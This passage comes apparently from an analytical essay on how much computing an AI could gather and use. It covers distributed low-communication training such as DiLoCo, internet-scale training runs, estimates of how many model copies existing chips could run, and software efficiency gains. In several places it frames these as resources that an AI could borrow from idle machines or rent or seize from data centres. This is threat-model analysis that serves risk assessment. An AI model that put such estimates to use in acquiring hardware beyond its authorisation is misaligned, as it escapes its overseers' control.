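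Data moves faster still inside a chip. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips shipped since 2022 can together move 70 million terabytes per second in and out of their memory, around 300,000 times as much data as the internet carries. ITU's *Mobile broadband traffic is growing faster* (2025) puts the year's internet traffic at 8.8 × 10^21 bytes, an average of 280 terabytes per second, which gives a similar ratio of about 250,000. Fewer than a hundred H100s, at 3.35 terabytes per second each, can match the internet's average traffic. The comparison is a little unfair, because it sets the chips' maximum speed against the internet's actual use, and no sensible program would send everything a chip reads from memory over a network. Still, a calculation that runs well on one machine can easily need to move data faster than any network could carry it.

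Companies can buy better connections between their own sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* works out a plan for training a model with 72 trillion parameters at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. Each step would take about five seconds, and the sites would then have a quarter of a second to exchange corrections. That requires 6 million gigabits per second between neighbouring sites, thirty times the capacity of the MAREA cable under the Atlantic. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

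Distance alone therefore does not rule out very large training runs. But this plan is less useful to an AI that wants to use existing hardware immediately, because somebody has to get permits and bury the cable. Long-distance fibre, like ordinary chip factories, takes time to build but needs no new invention. Some of this fibre is already in place. Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart, and Microsoft is linking its largest AI sites.

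### Delay over distance

A cable with more bandwidth carries more data per second, but the first bit arrives no sooner. Light takes about 5 microseconds to travel a kilometre through fibre, or 50 milliseconds for 10,000 km. If an AI's layers were spread around the world so that each token required ten hops of 10,000 km, the hops would add half a second per token. The AI would produce fewer than two tokens per second, however fast its chips were, and the hops would add more than eight minutes to a 1,000-token answer.

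The AI cannot start the next token early, because each token depends on the ones before it. It can work on other conversations while it waits, so its total output may stay high, but each conversation is still slow. Petals, which runs language models across computers connected over the internet, generates a single stream of text at up to six tokens per second for Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters, and up to four for Falcon, with 180 billion. That is fast enough for a chatbot but far too slow for a mind that is supposed to think much faster than people. Within one rack, by contrast, ten metres of fibre add a delay of only 50 billionths of a second.

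Training tolerates delay much better. In Epoch AI's 23-site plan, a signal takes 24 milliseconds to cross the network, which hardly matters when each training step lasts five seconds.

### Training with less communication

If sites cannot exchange data quickly, they can do it less often. Researchers at Google DeepMind published the best-known method in 2023 and called it DiLoCo, for "distributed low-communication". *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces its ideas to federated learning, in which phones and other devices train a shared model without handing over their users' data. DiLoCo works in rounds:

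1. Every site starts with the same model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy alone for a number of steps, *H*, which might be 100.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference sums up what its copy learned in the round.
4. The sites average their differences and apply the average to the model they all started with, as if it were one large correction.
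5. Every site takes the resulting model and begins the next round.

In symbols, let θ be the shared parameters at the start of a round and θ_m those of site *m* at the end. With *M* sites, the average difference is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θ_m)

Setting the new parameters to θ − Δ would average the copies. DiLoCo does much better by adding momentum, which carries part of each correction into the next.

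The sites now communicate once every *H* steps, so they send *H* times less data. The original experiments raised *H* as high as 500 with only a small loss of quality. The loss grows with *H* because the copies drift apart while they train separately, and an average of very different corrections may suit none of the copies.

Later versions also shrink each message. Streaming DiLoCo rounds every number to 4 bits and sends the model in pieces while training continues. SparseLoCo divides the corrections into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest from each, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. Each site saves whatever it did not send and adds it to the next round. SparseLoCo's messages are 146 times smaller than full 32-bit corrections. The trillion-parameter update from the earlier example would shrink to 27 gigabytes and take 36 minutes to send over the home line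 instead of 44 hours. It would also be sent only once per round.

Both methods still make every site wait for the slowest. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues (2026) removed this wait in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. Their coordinating program merges the updates that have arrived without waiting for the rest, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more data. They simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, so a chip failed about every half-minute. With the chips split into eight independent groups, 88% of the available time went to useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training, even when it could continue on fewer chips after a failure. Models trained in the two ways scored about equally well on standard tests, at sizes up to 9 billion parameters.

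One of their experiments comes close to what an AI would do if it borrowed other people's idle chips. They trained a small model on four groups of chips and added twelve more groups for half of the computation, as though other users had gone home for the night. Training time fell to 62% of the original, almost exactly the best possible result, since half the work ran at normal speed and half at four times that speed. Conventional training took 80% of its original time, and when fewer groups were added, it took longer than with no extra chips. The new system could also combine two generations of Google's chips in one run.

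*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used the method to train a model of 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States. The links between regions ran at 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centres can provide. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for conventional training.

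The effect of using many more sites is less clear. Epoch AI interprets earlier DiLoCo results as showing that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If the same trend continued to 10,000 sites, a run would need six times as much compute as a single-site run to reach the same quality. Google's newer version shows no clear loss with eight groups, but nobody has tested anything near 10,000.

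### Training over the open internet

As of March 2026, the largest training run over the open internet had produced a model with 72 billion parameters from 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, let anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips join. A program tested whether participants' updates improved the model, and a blockchain system paid for useful ones. At least 70 participants contributed at some point, but only about 17 at a time. That makes some 135 chips, about as many as two server racks hold.

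In each round, the participants' chips computed for 20 minutes and then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates using SparseLoCo, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet, spent over eight minutes communicating for every 38 minutes of computing, on a model one seventh the size. Lidin and colleagues report that participants uploaded at no more than 110 megabits per second, but at that speed an update of about 2 gigabytes would take more than two minutes to send, not 70 seconds. The real limit may have been 110 megabytes per second, which few homes have.

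Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Meta's Llama 2 (2023), which has a similar number of parameters and was trained on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%. The AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449* judges that Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024. Training it took about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, by the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The largest runs in data centres have used at least 200 times as much. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* reported in April 2026 that the same network was planning a much larger model.

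Epoch AI concludes that bandwidth is not the reason internet training lags so far behind training in data centres. Most known methods of saving bandwidth can be combined, and Epoch AI calculates that a few of them would have let INTELLECT-1's developers train a model eight times larger. Internet training runs have grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, while the largest data-centre runs have grown fivefold a year. If both trends continued, internet training would catch up in five or six years. Epoch AI doubts they will continue, because it does not expect the networks to attract enough hardware.

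Some of the evidence comes from volunteer computing, in which people donate their computers' spare time. Gensyn's *GPT@home* traces the idea back to SETI@home, which searched radio-telescope recordings for signs of alien life. The largest such project, Folding@home, simulates how proteins move. A server sends each computer a piece of a simulation, and the computer returns a result hours or days later without contacting the others. When volunteers rushed to join in spring 2020, Folding@home reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, more than the 500 fastest supercomputers combined. In 100 days, that much computing power could perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train a model on the scale of GPT-4. But about 2,400 H100s have the same rated speed, and the largest data centre now holds several hundred times as many.

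Paying people for the use of their computers can attract more hardware than asking for volunteers. Epoch AI values Bitcoin mining equipment at about $30 billion, enough to buy an AI data centre big enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Based partly on this example, it infers that internet training networks could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000, but it does not expect them to match the largest data-centre runs this decade.

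A superintelligence might not have this problem, because an AI that could rent or seize large data centres would not need the thousands of hobbyists and small companies whose contributions Epoch AI is trying to estimate. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes big companies linking their own sites from communities training models over the internet. Linking large sites is easier, and the 86 that Epoch AI tracks hold 44% of the world's AI compute. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of lost quality, a training run across all 86 would need about 2.4 times as much compute as a run in one place, but it would still accomplish roughly five times as much training as Colossus 2 alone. This crude estimate treats the sites as equal in size and assumes that the links between them are good enough.

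### Which work scatters well

Independent copies of a trained model can run very well on scattered computers, provided that each site has enough memory for a whole copy. Each site has to download the model once, and after that the copies exchange only text. A copy that writes 100 tokens per second produces about 400 bytes per second, so the home internet line from the earlier example could carry the output of 30,000 copies.

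Searches work in the same way. A central program can send out thousands of possible approaches to a proof, or sections of code to check for flaws, and wait for short answers. Small experiments also scatter well, because a researcher who wants to compare 500 ways of training a small model can run each on a different machine. (Whether research speeds up in proportion to the number of copies working on it is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

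Some large training jobs now resemble searches. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The attempts take much of the compute, and machines anywhere can produce them, even with a version of the model that is a few training steps out of date. INTELLECT-2 was trained this way on more than 800 machines, and those making attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the model.

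Two kinds of work are hard to spread across distant computers. The first is running a single mind very fast, which requires chips that are close together because sending data over long distances delays every token. The second is the very largest training runs, though some of their difficulties arise even in a single building. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimated that, with 2024 technology, a three-month run could not efficiently exceed about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, because moving data would take longer than the arithmetic. All the AI chips running at the end of 2025 could perform nearly twice that in three months at 30% of their rated speed. Newer hardware has probably raised the limit, since Epoch AI's 23-site plan assumes a run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP.

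Better algorithms could make it easier to spread large training runs across scattered computers. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets copies of the model differ slightly rather than making them match after each round, so machines on slow connections spend less time waiting. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training at four sites joined by long-distance fibre. A small model trained to completion needed about 5 bits for each number sent, while 1 was enough for a language model early in its training. Better signal coding could send at most 2.8 times as many updates down the same fibre. Larger savings would have to come from sending fewer numbers or sending them less often. SparseLoCo already averages about a fifth of a bit per parameter, and nobody knows how much further a far better researcher could reduce that.

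A single fast mind spread across scattered computers has less room for improvement, because no algorithm can shorten the time light takes to cross an ocean. An AI could reduce the number of crossings by doing more of its thinking locally, or avoid them by shrinking enough to fit in one rack.

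## How many minds could existing chips run, and how fast?

Running independent copies of a trained model is one of the easiest jobs to spread across scattered chips, so the number of copies is a natural measure of what an AI could do with the hardware it gathers. A first estimate of that number is the amount of arithmetic the chips can do divided by the amount one copy requires.

For each token that a language model writes, the chips do one multiplication and one addition with every active parameter, so a model with *N* active parameters needs about 2*N* FLOP per token. (Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and those are the active ones.) This gives

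copies = (chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilisation) / (2*N* × tokens per second per copy)

where utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that they reach in practice. Take 100,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, running a model with a trillion active parameters. They perform 4 × 10^19 useful FLOP/s and each token takes 2 × 10^12, so they can produce at most 20 million tokens per second. That is enough for 2 million copies writing 10 tokens per second each.

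A lab that has just trained a model has the chips to run a great many copies of it. *Counting AGIs*, a LessWrong post that collects such estimates, describes Tom Davidson's calculation for OpenAI's GPT-4. Davidson assumed that training took 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 115 days, so the chips performed about 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. If GPT-4 had 500 billion parameters, it would need 10^12 FLOP per token, so the same chips could produce 3 million tokens per second, enough to run 300,000 copies at 10 tokens per second each.

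The size of the model cancels out of this calculation. Training on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* FLOP, so chips that finish the job in *T* seconds can afterwards produce

6*ND* / (2*N* × *T*) = 3*D*/*T* tokens per second

In the time it took to train a model, copies of it running on the same chips could write three times as much text as it was trained on. If developers train bigger models on more data in about the same time, the training chips can run more copies of each new generation. Davidson assumed that GPT-5 and GPT-6 would each have ten times the data and parameters of the model before, which gave 3 million copies of GPT-5 and 30 million of GPT-6.

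### Memory

These numbers are upper limits because they are based only on arithmetic, and each copy also needs memory. The chips store intermediate results for everything a copy has read and written, called a KV cache, so that they don't have to process the whole conversation again for every new token. Epoch AI's figures for Kimi K2.6 imply a cache of about 33 kilobytes per token, or 33 gigabytes for a million tokens. Coding agents do work at such lengths. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* (2026) reports that a single task for OpenAI's coding agent can involve 400,000 to 2 million tokens of input in total, and *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) introduced a test of coding agents with conversations up to a million tokens long.

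If the 100,000 H100s are divided into groups of 32, each group has 2.56 terabytes of memory. The model's parameters take up 1 terabyte at 8 bits each, which leaves 1.56 terabytes for caches. Each group has to run 640 copies to reach 2 million in total, so each copy gets 2.4 gigabytes, enough for about 74,000 tokens if its cache is as compact as Kimi's. If every copy needs a million tokens, only 47 fit in a group, and the total drops to about 150,000. A model with a trillion active parameters would probably need a bigger cache per token than Kimi, so the true number could be even lower.

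Memory also limits speed, because the chips have to read the parameters again for every token. Batching reduces this problem by letting the chips read the parameters once to advance many conversations by a token each. For Kimi K2.6 on a rack of 72 GB200 chips, with prompts of 8,000 tokens, Epoch AI calculates that writing 1,000 tokens in each of *B* conversations takes about 868 + 0.5*B* milliseconds. The 868 is for reading parameters and the 0.5*B* is for reading caches. With 100 conversations, the rack would produce about 109,000 tokens per second in total. With 870, it would produce 670,000, with each conversation only 30% slower. Beyond that point arithmetic becomes the limit, and adding conversations only makes each one slower. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches the limit at just 130 conversations.

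Real systems do worse than this. Epoch AI had to assume 30% of the rated memory speed and 65% of the rated arithmetic speed to match actual test runs. In a separate estimate for OpenAI, Epoch AI put the overall utilisation of chips that run models at 5 to 30%. At 10% utilisation instead of 40%, the chips could run 500,000 copies instead of 2 million, even if memory has room for all 2 million.

Newer chips ease the shortage of memory. As mentioned earlier, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in the year that its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times, so each unit of arithmetic capacity could support nearly 80% more agents by the end of the year. The index behind that finding, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026), rates chips on their memory and their communication with other chips as well as on FLOP/s.

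The difference between individual chips can be far greater. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) introduced a test that replays real coding sessions and counts how many agents a system can run without falling below a set speed. Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that Nvidia's GB300 ran 57.5 agents per chip on this test and the older H200 ran 1.4, though the GB300's rated arithmetic speed is only a few times higher. The test favors the newer chip because the model used, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is very large, and an H200 server has little memory left for caches after loading it. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) notes that agents doing different jobs need very different amounts of memory for each unit of arithmetic, so no single conversion from chips to agents works for all of them.

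### Estimates of the digital workforce

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) gives the largest recent estimate. It is based on the supply of high-bandwidth memory rather than on arithmetic capacity, because that memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make. The paper takes projected memory shipments from 2025 to 2027, calculates how many GB300 chips they could supply, and multiplies by the number of agents each chip could run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind today's coding tools.

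Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that 33 to 171 million agents could run the most capable models at once. The number depends heavily on the model. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, gives 30 to 60 million for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro. At 57.5 agents per chip, 1.9 billion agents would need 33 million GB300s, which suggests that each chip could run only one to five agents using the most capable models.

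Li and Bye convert agents into workers by counting hours. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times a 40-hour week. The top models would therefore supply as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with an estimated 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. This conversion treats an agent's hour as equal to a person's, although agents often work faster and sometimes worse.

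Many of those chips do not exist yet. If arithmetic capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, capacity at the end of 2026 will be about 38% of what it will be at the end of 2027. If capacity to run agents keeps growing 4.6-fold a year, the share will be only 22%. Applying these shares to the range of 33 to 171 million agents suggests that the chips sold by the end of 2026 could run between 7 and 65 million agents with the best models. This would use every chip, leaving none for training or experiments.

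In 2025 Epoch AI used a different method to estimate how many digital workers OpenAI alone could deploy. It first estimated how many tokens GPT-5 processed per day. OpenAI had about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running models, which could perform about 10^25 useful FLOP per day, and GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion FLOP per token. Epoch AI combined the estimate from these figures with one based on ChatGPT's message counts and arrived at 19 trillion tokens per day.

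Epoch AI then converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first assumed that people think at about 380 words per minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so GPT-5's daily tokens matched the thinking of 80 million people. The second used tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which GPT-5 needed 100,000 to a million tokens to complete software tasks that took people an hour. At that rate, a day's work takes 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which gives 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to 300 million.

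The estimate depends as much on the conversion from tokens to human work as on the hardware. The 20 million tokens per second in the opening example come to 1.7 trillion a day. That is the work of about 7 million people by the thinking-speed measure, but about 200,000 by the most demanding version of the software measure.

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives a third estimate, as part of the AI 2027 scenario, in which a company builds superintelligence by the end of 2027. Dean expected the leading company to use 6% of its compute, about a million H100-equivalents, to run AI researchers. The forecast's summary gives about a million copies thinking at 500 words per second, which it equates to 50 times human speed. A more detailed table gives 600,000 copies at 430 tokens per second. Multiplying copies by speed gives as much thinking as 50 million people in the first case and about 19 million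 in the second.

Dean's hardware forecast has held up well so far. Dean predicted that the world would have 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, and the actual figure will probably be higher. But the estimate of the number of copies is only partly about what existing hardware could do, because it also relies on chips designed specifically for running models and on better algorithms that shrink the best model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027.

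| Estimate | Chips included | What counts as one person | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, in *Counting AGIs* | Those that trained GPT-4 | 10 tokens per second | 300,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Those OpenAI used to run models | 240,000 to 8 million tokens per working day | 7 million |
| Dean | 6% of the leading company's, late 2027 | 10 words of thought per second | 19 to 50 million |
| Li and Bye | All those shipped from 2025 to 2027 | 40 hours of an agent's time per week | 140 to 700 million |

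*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) gives a much lower worldwide estimate of 6.8 million digital employees, but argues that they could write as much code and as many documents as 68 to 680 million people, because they write 10 to 100 times as fast. Their advantage disappears when they have to click through ordinary desktop software. On OSWorld, a test of such work, the best agent at the time completed 72.7% of the tasks, compared with 72.4% for people. Agents also needed 1.4 to 2.7 times as many steps.

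### Copies against speed

An AI can use the same chips to run more copies of itself or to run each copy faster. Dean works through both extremes for 1,000 of the specialised chips expected in 2027, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory and able to read 720 terabytes per second. The example model has 10 trillion parameters, which take up 5 terabytes at 4 bits each.

The number of copies is highest when each chip holds a whole model and fills the rest of its memory with the caches of 440 conversations. The chip reads 16 terabytes at each step, so it can take 45 steps per second. The 1,000 chips together run 440,000 copies, each at 45 tokens per second.

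To maximize speed, each group of ten chips shares one model and handles only ten conversations. The 1,000 chips can together read 7,200 terabytes per second, and each step across all of them requires reading 5.3 terabytes. They can therefore run 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second, provided that the links between chips keep up. Compared with the previous setup, each copy is 30 times as fast, but there are only 1/440 as many. Total output falls from 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million, so an AI that chose speed would lose more than nine tenths of its total output.

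Existing Nvidia hardware has a lower top speed for large models. Epoch AI found that each pass through the model on these systems involves about 5 milliseconds of delay on top of the time for arithmetic and memory. This delay alone limits a conversation to 200 passes per second. Speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass, roughly triples the speed. That raises the limit for a single conversation to around 600 tokens per second, or 70 times the pace of human thought by the 380-words-per-minute measure.

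Some chips are designed for speed. Cerebras's WSE-3 is a single chip made from an entire silicon wafer. It keeps its data in memory on the chip itself and can read 21,000 terabytes per second, 5,800 times as much as an H100. Dean puts its cost at $2 to 3 million, about 60 times that of an H100, so its memory speed per dollar is nearly a hundred times higher. But it holds only 44 gigabytes. Storing a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits per parameter would take twelve of them, costing $24 to 36 million, and conversations would need additional memory. Epoch AI's count of the world's AI chips doesn't include Cerebras chips.

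By June 2026, developers could already use a model that wrote more than 1,000 tokens per second. *AA-AgentPerf and the Infrastructure Bottleneck* recommends this model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, for simple edits and the slower GPT-5.5 for complex reasoning. A thousand tokens per second is about 120 times the pace of human thought in words, but it would not make an AI 120 times as fast at completing tasks. If a task that takes a person an hour requires 100,000 to a million tokens, as it did for GPT-5, a model at that speed would finish in 100 to 1,000 seconds, or 4 to 36 times as fast as the person.

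Running fewer, faster copies can still be worthwhile when each step of a problem depends on the one before. Dean expects AI companies to shift towards them in 2028, as additional copies bring less and less benefit.

### Dividing by the brain

The second way to count minds does not depend on any particular AI model. It divides the world's computing power by an estimate of how much the human brain uses. The best-known estimate is from Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy called *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*

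One of Carlsmith's methods counts the signals that pass through the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each passes on an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second, which makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second in total. If a computer needs 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each signal, it needs 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s to reproduce them all. After comparing several methods, Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software.

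An H100 also performs about 10^15 FLOP/s, so by the central estimate one H100-equivalent matches the computing power of one brain. The world's AI chips in mid-2026 would match about 30 million brains, or from 300,000 to 3 billion across the full range of estimates.

Counting tokens usually gives far more minds than this. Epoch AI calculates that the brain method would have given OpenAI about 100,000 digital workers in 2025. (Epoch describes this as 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but it is only 60 or 70 times smaller.) The methods differ because GPT-5 used very little arithmetic per word. At 8 tokens per second, roughly the pace of human thought, it would need 1 to 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, at least 200 times less than the central estimate for the brain. Either the brain does a lot of computation that an AI could do without, or a token from GPT-5 represents much less thinking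 than a word in a person's head, or both. GPT-5 needed far fewer tokens to translate a text than a person's thinking time would suggest, but there were also many jobs people could do that it could not, however many tokens it used.

Memory is a serious objection to equating one H100 with one brain. If each of the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses stores just one byte, a brain holds 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so it would take 1,250 to 12,500 of them to hold one brain. The chips of mid-2026 would then have room for only about 2,500 to 25,000 separate brains, even though they could do the arithmetic for 30 million.

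Batching mostly overcomes this objection if the minds are copies. Thousands of copies can share one set of parameters, so each needs separate memory only for its cache. People can't share memory like this because everyone's synapses are different. AI copies would lose this advantage if each kept learning by changing its own parameters. Running many copies would therefore require keeping their parameters the same, perhaps by periodically retraining the shared model on what they had learned.

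Whether software can match the brain's algorithm is harder to settle. Carlsmith's estimate assumes the right software, and nobody knows how to write a program that does everything a brain does with 10^15 FLOP/s. The first program with all of the brain's abilities might need a thousand times as much computation, as inefficient programs often do, and the world's chips could then run 30,000 such minds instead of 30 million. But software might also need less computation than the brain. Evolution had to build brains from slow, noisy cells that grow from an embryo, and we have no reason to think it found the most efficient way to do mathematics or write code. The brain shows that human-level thinking is possible with the amount of computation it uses, whatever that amount is, but gives little indication of how close an AI's first attempt would come.

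### From many copies to superintelligence

All these counts assume that each copy does its work properly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports a November 2026 test of Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Small error rates add up over long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, and cannot notice its mistakes, will complete a twenty-step task only 36% of the time. Rerunning failed tasks and checking the results takes chips that could have run other copies. These errors are a good reason to discount estimates of how much work today's agents could do, but a weaker reason to discount estimates for a superintelligence, which by definition would make fewer such mistakes than the best human experts.

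Coordination would be a problem for any large group of copies, however clever each one was. In a report published by Epoch AI in July 2026, Phil Trammell argues that even with millions of virtual researchers, difficulty dividing up the work and recombining it could limit progress. A million copies writing 10 tokens per second each produce 10 million tokens per second. A copy that can hold a million tokens in its cache has room for a tenth of a second of the group's output. The copies would have to summarise their work for each other and would lose detail each time, as people in large organisations do. But they would have some advantages over people, since they would all start with the same knowledge and could pass on exact records of what they had tried.

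It is also unclear whether any number of human-level copies would amount to a superintelligence. In Bostrom's terms, a million of them would be a collective superintelligence, and copies running at 50 times human speed would be a speed superintelligence. Either could do research that no human organisation could match, particularly in mathematics and programming, where a copy can try many ideas and a computer can check which ones work. But copies of one model share its weaknesses, so if a problem needs an idea that the model can almost never produce, a million attempts may all fail for the same reason.

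An AI that could have such ideas might have to be much larger. Suppose a superintelligence had 100 trillion active parameters. At 10% utilisation, the world's chips in mid-2026 could run it at a total of about 15 million tokens per second, enough for 1.5 million copies at 10 tokens per second each if memory allowed. That is still far more than the roughly 10,000 people the leading AI labs together employed in 2025. But at 4 bits each, the model's parameters alone would fill the memory of about four racks of GB200s, so it would be hard to run very fast.

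Dean assumes the reverse, that the best AI becomes vastly superhuman while shrinking to a fifth of its size. With 2 trillion active parameters, the same chips could run about 75 million copies at the same speed, again if they had enough memory. The fiftyfold difference between the two cases comes entirely from software.

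## How much more could better software get from the same chips?

Better software can get more from the same chips in two ways. Engineering makes the same calculation run faster, up to a known limit, for instance by delivering data to a chip before the chip needs it. A new algorithm reaches the same result through a different calculation that takes fewer operations, and the limit on those savings isn't known.

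### Tuning the same calculation

Badly written code can waste nearly all of a computer's power. The best-known example is from *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* (2020), in which MIT computer scientist Charles Leiserson and colleagues multiplied two 4,096-by-4,096 tables of numbers on one 18-core machine. A simple Python program took about seven hours. Their fastest version did the same 137 billion operations in 0.41 seconds, over 60,000 times faster.

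An earlier version of the example, which Leiserson (2018), in *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, used for teaching, gained about 53,000 times in these steps:

- Rewriting the program in C, which a compiler turns into machine instructions in advance, made it 18 times faster.
- Changing the order of the loops, so that the program read numbers stored next to each other, gave another 6.5 times.
- Switching on the compiler's own optimisations gave 3.3 times.
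- Using all 18 cores instead of one gave 18 times.
- Cutting the tables into blocks that fit in the fastest memory, and handling several numbers with each instruction, gave nearly 8 times.

AI code has far less room for improvement. A language model mostly multiplies tables of numbers, and AI developers rarely write the code for that themselves. They call libraries that specialists have spent years tuning. In the teaching example, Intel's own library took 0.41 seconds and the best hand-written version took 0.39, so a programmer could have gotten almost all of the speedup by calling the library.

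The best version reached only 42% of the processor's rated speed. Well-run training jobs on AI chips reach a similar percentage. Perfect engineering could make a job running at 40% of rated speed at most 1/0.4 = 2.5 times faster.

That limit assumes the numbers keep the same width. A program running at 40% of the 16-bit peak would run five times faster at the full 8-bit peak, which is usually twice as high. But labs already do some of their work in 8 bits or fewer, and using fewer bits eventually makes a model worse.

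Chips that run finished models seem to have more unused capacity. OpenAI's are estimated to use 5 to 30% of their arithmetic capacity, so using all of it would increase their output 3 to 20 times. But memory speed often limits these chips more than arithmetic does. If they run at 30% of their rated memory speed, the figure mentioned in the previous section, reaching the full speed would increase output about 3.3 times.

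Past gains from engineering also look modest. Gundlach (2026), in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, compares what OpenAI paid to train its largest GPT-2 model in 2019, about $43,000 to $50,000, with the $672 that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy spent to reproduce it in 2024. Hardware had become about ten times cheaper per operation, and Karpathy needed about a third as many operations, mostly because of better data. That leaves a gain of a little over a factor of two from engineering in five years. The estimate is rough because some inputs could be off by a factor of four. Gundlach adds that much engineering is meant instead to make it possible to train models that would otherwise be too big.

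Google has measured what an AI can recover from a system that is already well run. In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs the changed versions and builds on the best ones. Its new rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve also made one piece of the code for training Google's Gemini models 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1% because the chips spend most of their time on other code.

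If the 0.7% applied equally to Google's AI chips, it would free about 28,000 of the 4 million H100-equivalents that Google had running at the end of 2025. Renting that many would cost about $450 million a year at OpenAI's average cost, but they would add very little capability. A superintelligence could probably recover more than 0.7%, since AlphaEvolve is far from a superintelligence. But even a perfect engineer could not exceed the limits above, and a gain of more than about tenfold would have to come from algorithms.

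### New algorithms on old machines

Chess shows how much new algorithms can do for old hardware. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 custom chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Hippke, in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), estimated that a recent version of the free program Stockfish would play at the same level on a 486 desktop computer from 1994. Hippke also estimated that modern chess algorithms are equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computing power, or ten years of hardware progress.

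They might have struggled to find it, though. Stockfish's developers test each change by playing thousands of games on volunteers' computers, and nobody had that much computing power to spare in 1994. Hippke also found that chess programs built on neural networks, which most resemble today's AI, lose more of their strength on slow hardware than the older kind does.

The NanoGPT speedrun is a similar contest for language models. Volunteers race to train a model with about 124 million parameters, the size of OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model, until it predicts text with a fixed accuracy. Everyone uses eight H100 chips and the same data, so only the software changes.

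Training took 45 minutes when the contest began in 2024. According to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, the record had fallen to 3 minutes by January 2025 and later that year to 2 minutes 20 seconds. In May 2026 a group of Yale students brought it to 81.2 seconds. *modded nanoGPT WR*, by one of the students (djdumpling, 2026), describes dozens of failed experiments on the way to a 0.6-second improvement. In June, Backlist (2026) reported that AI research software from the company Recursive had cut the time to 77.34 seconds.

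That makes training 35 times faster in about two years on the same hardware. Contestants gained a factor of 15 in the first eight months, but only a further 2.3 in the next seventeen.

The speedrun's contestants gained so much early on because they started from an old recipe. By March 2026, training was 31 times faster than at the start. Techniques taken directly from published work accounted for a factor of 6.7, adaptations of earlier ideas for 3.0, and ideas invented during the speedrun for only 1.6. A leading lab already uses most of the published techniques, so it could not repeat the larger part of this gain. It could still use some of the inventions, as Moonshot did when it trained its Kimi K2 model with Muon, a method for adjusting parameters that came out of the speedrun.

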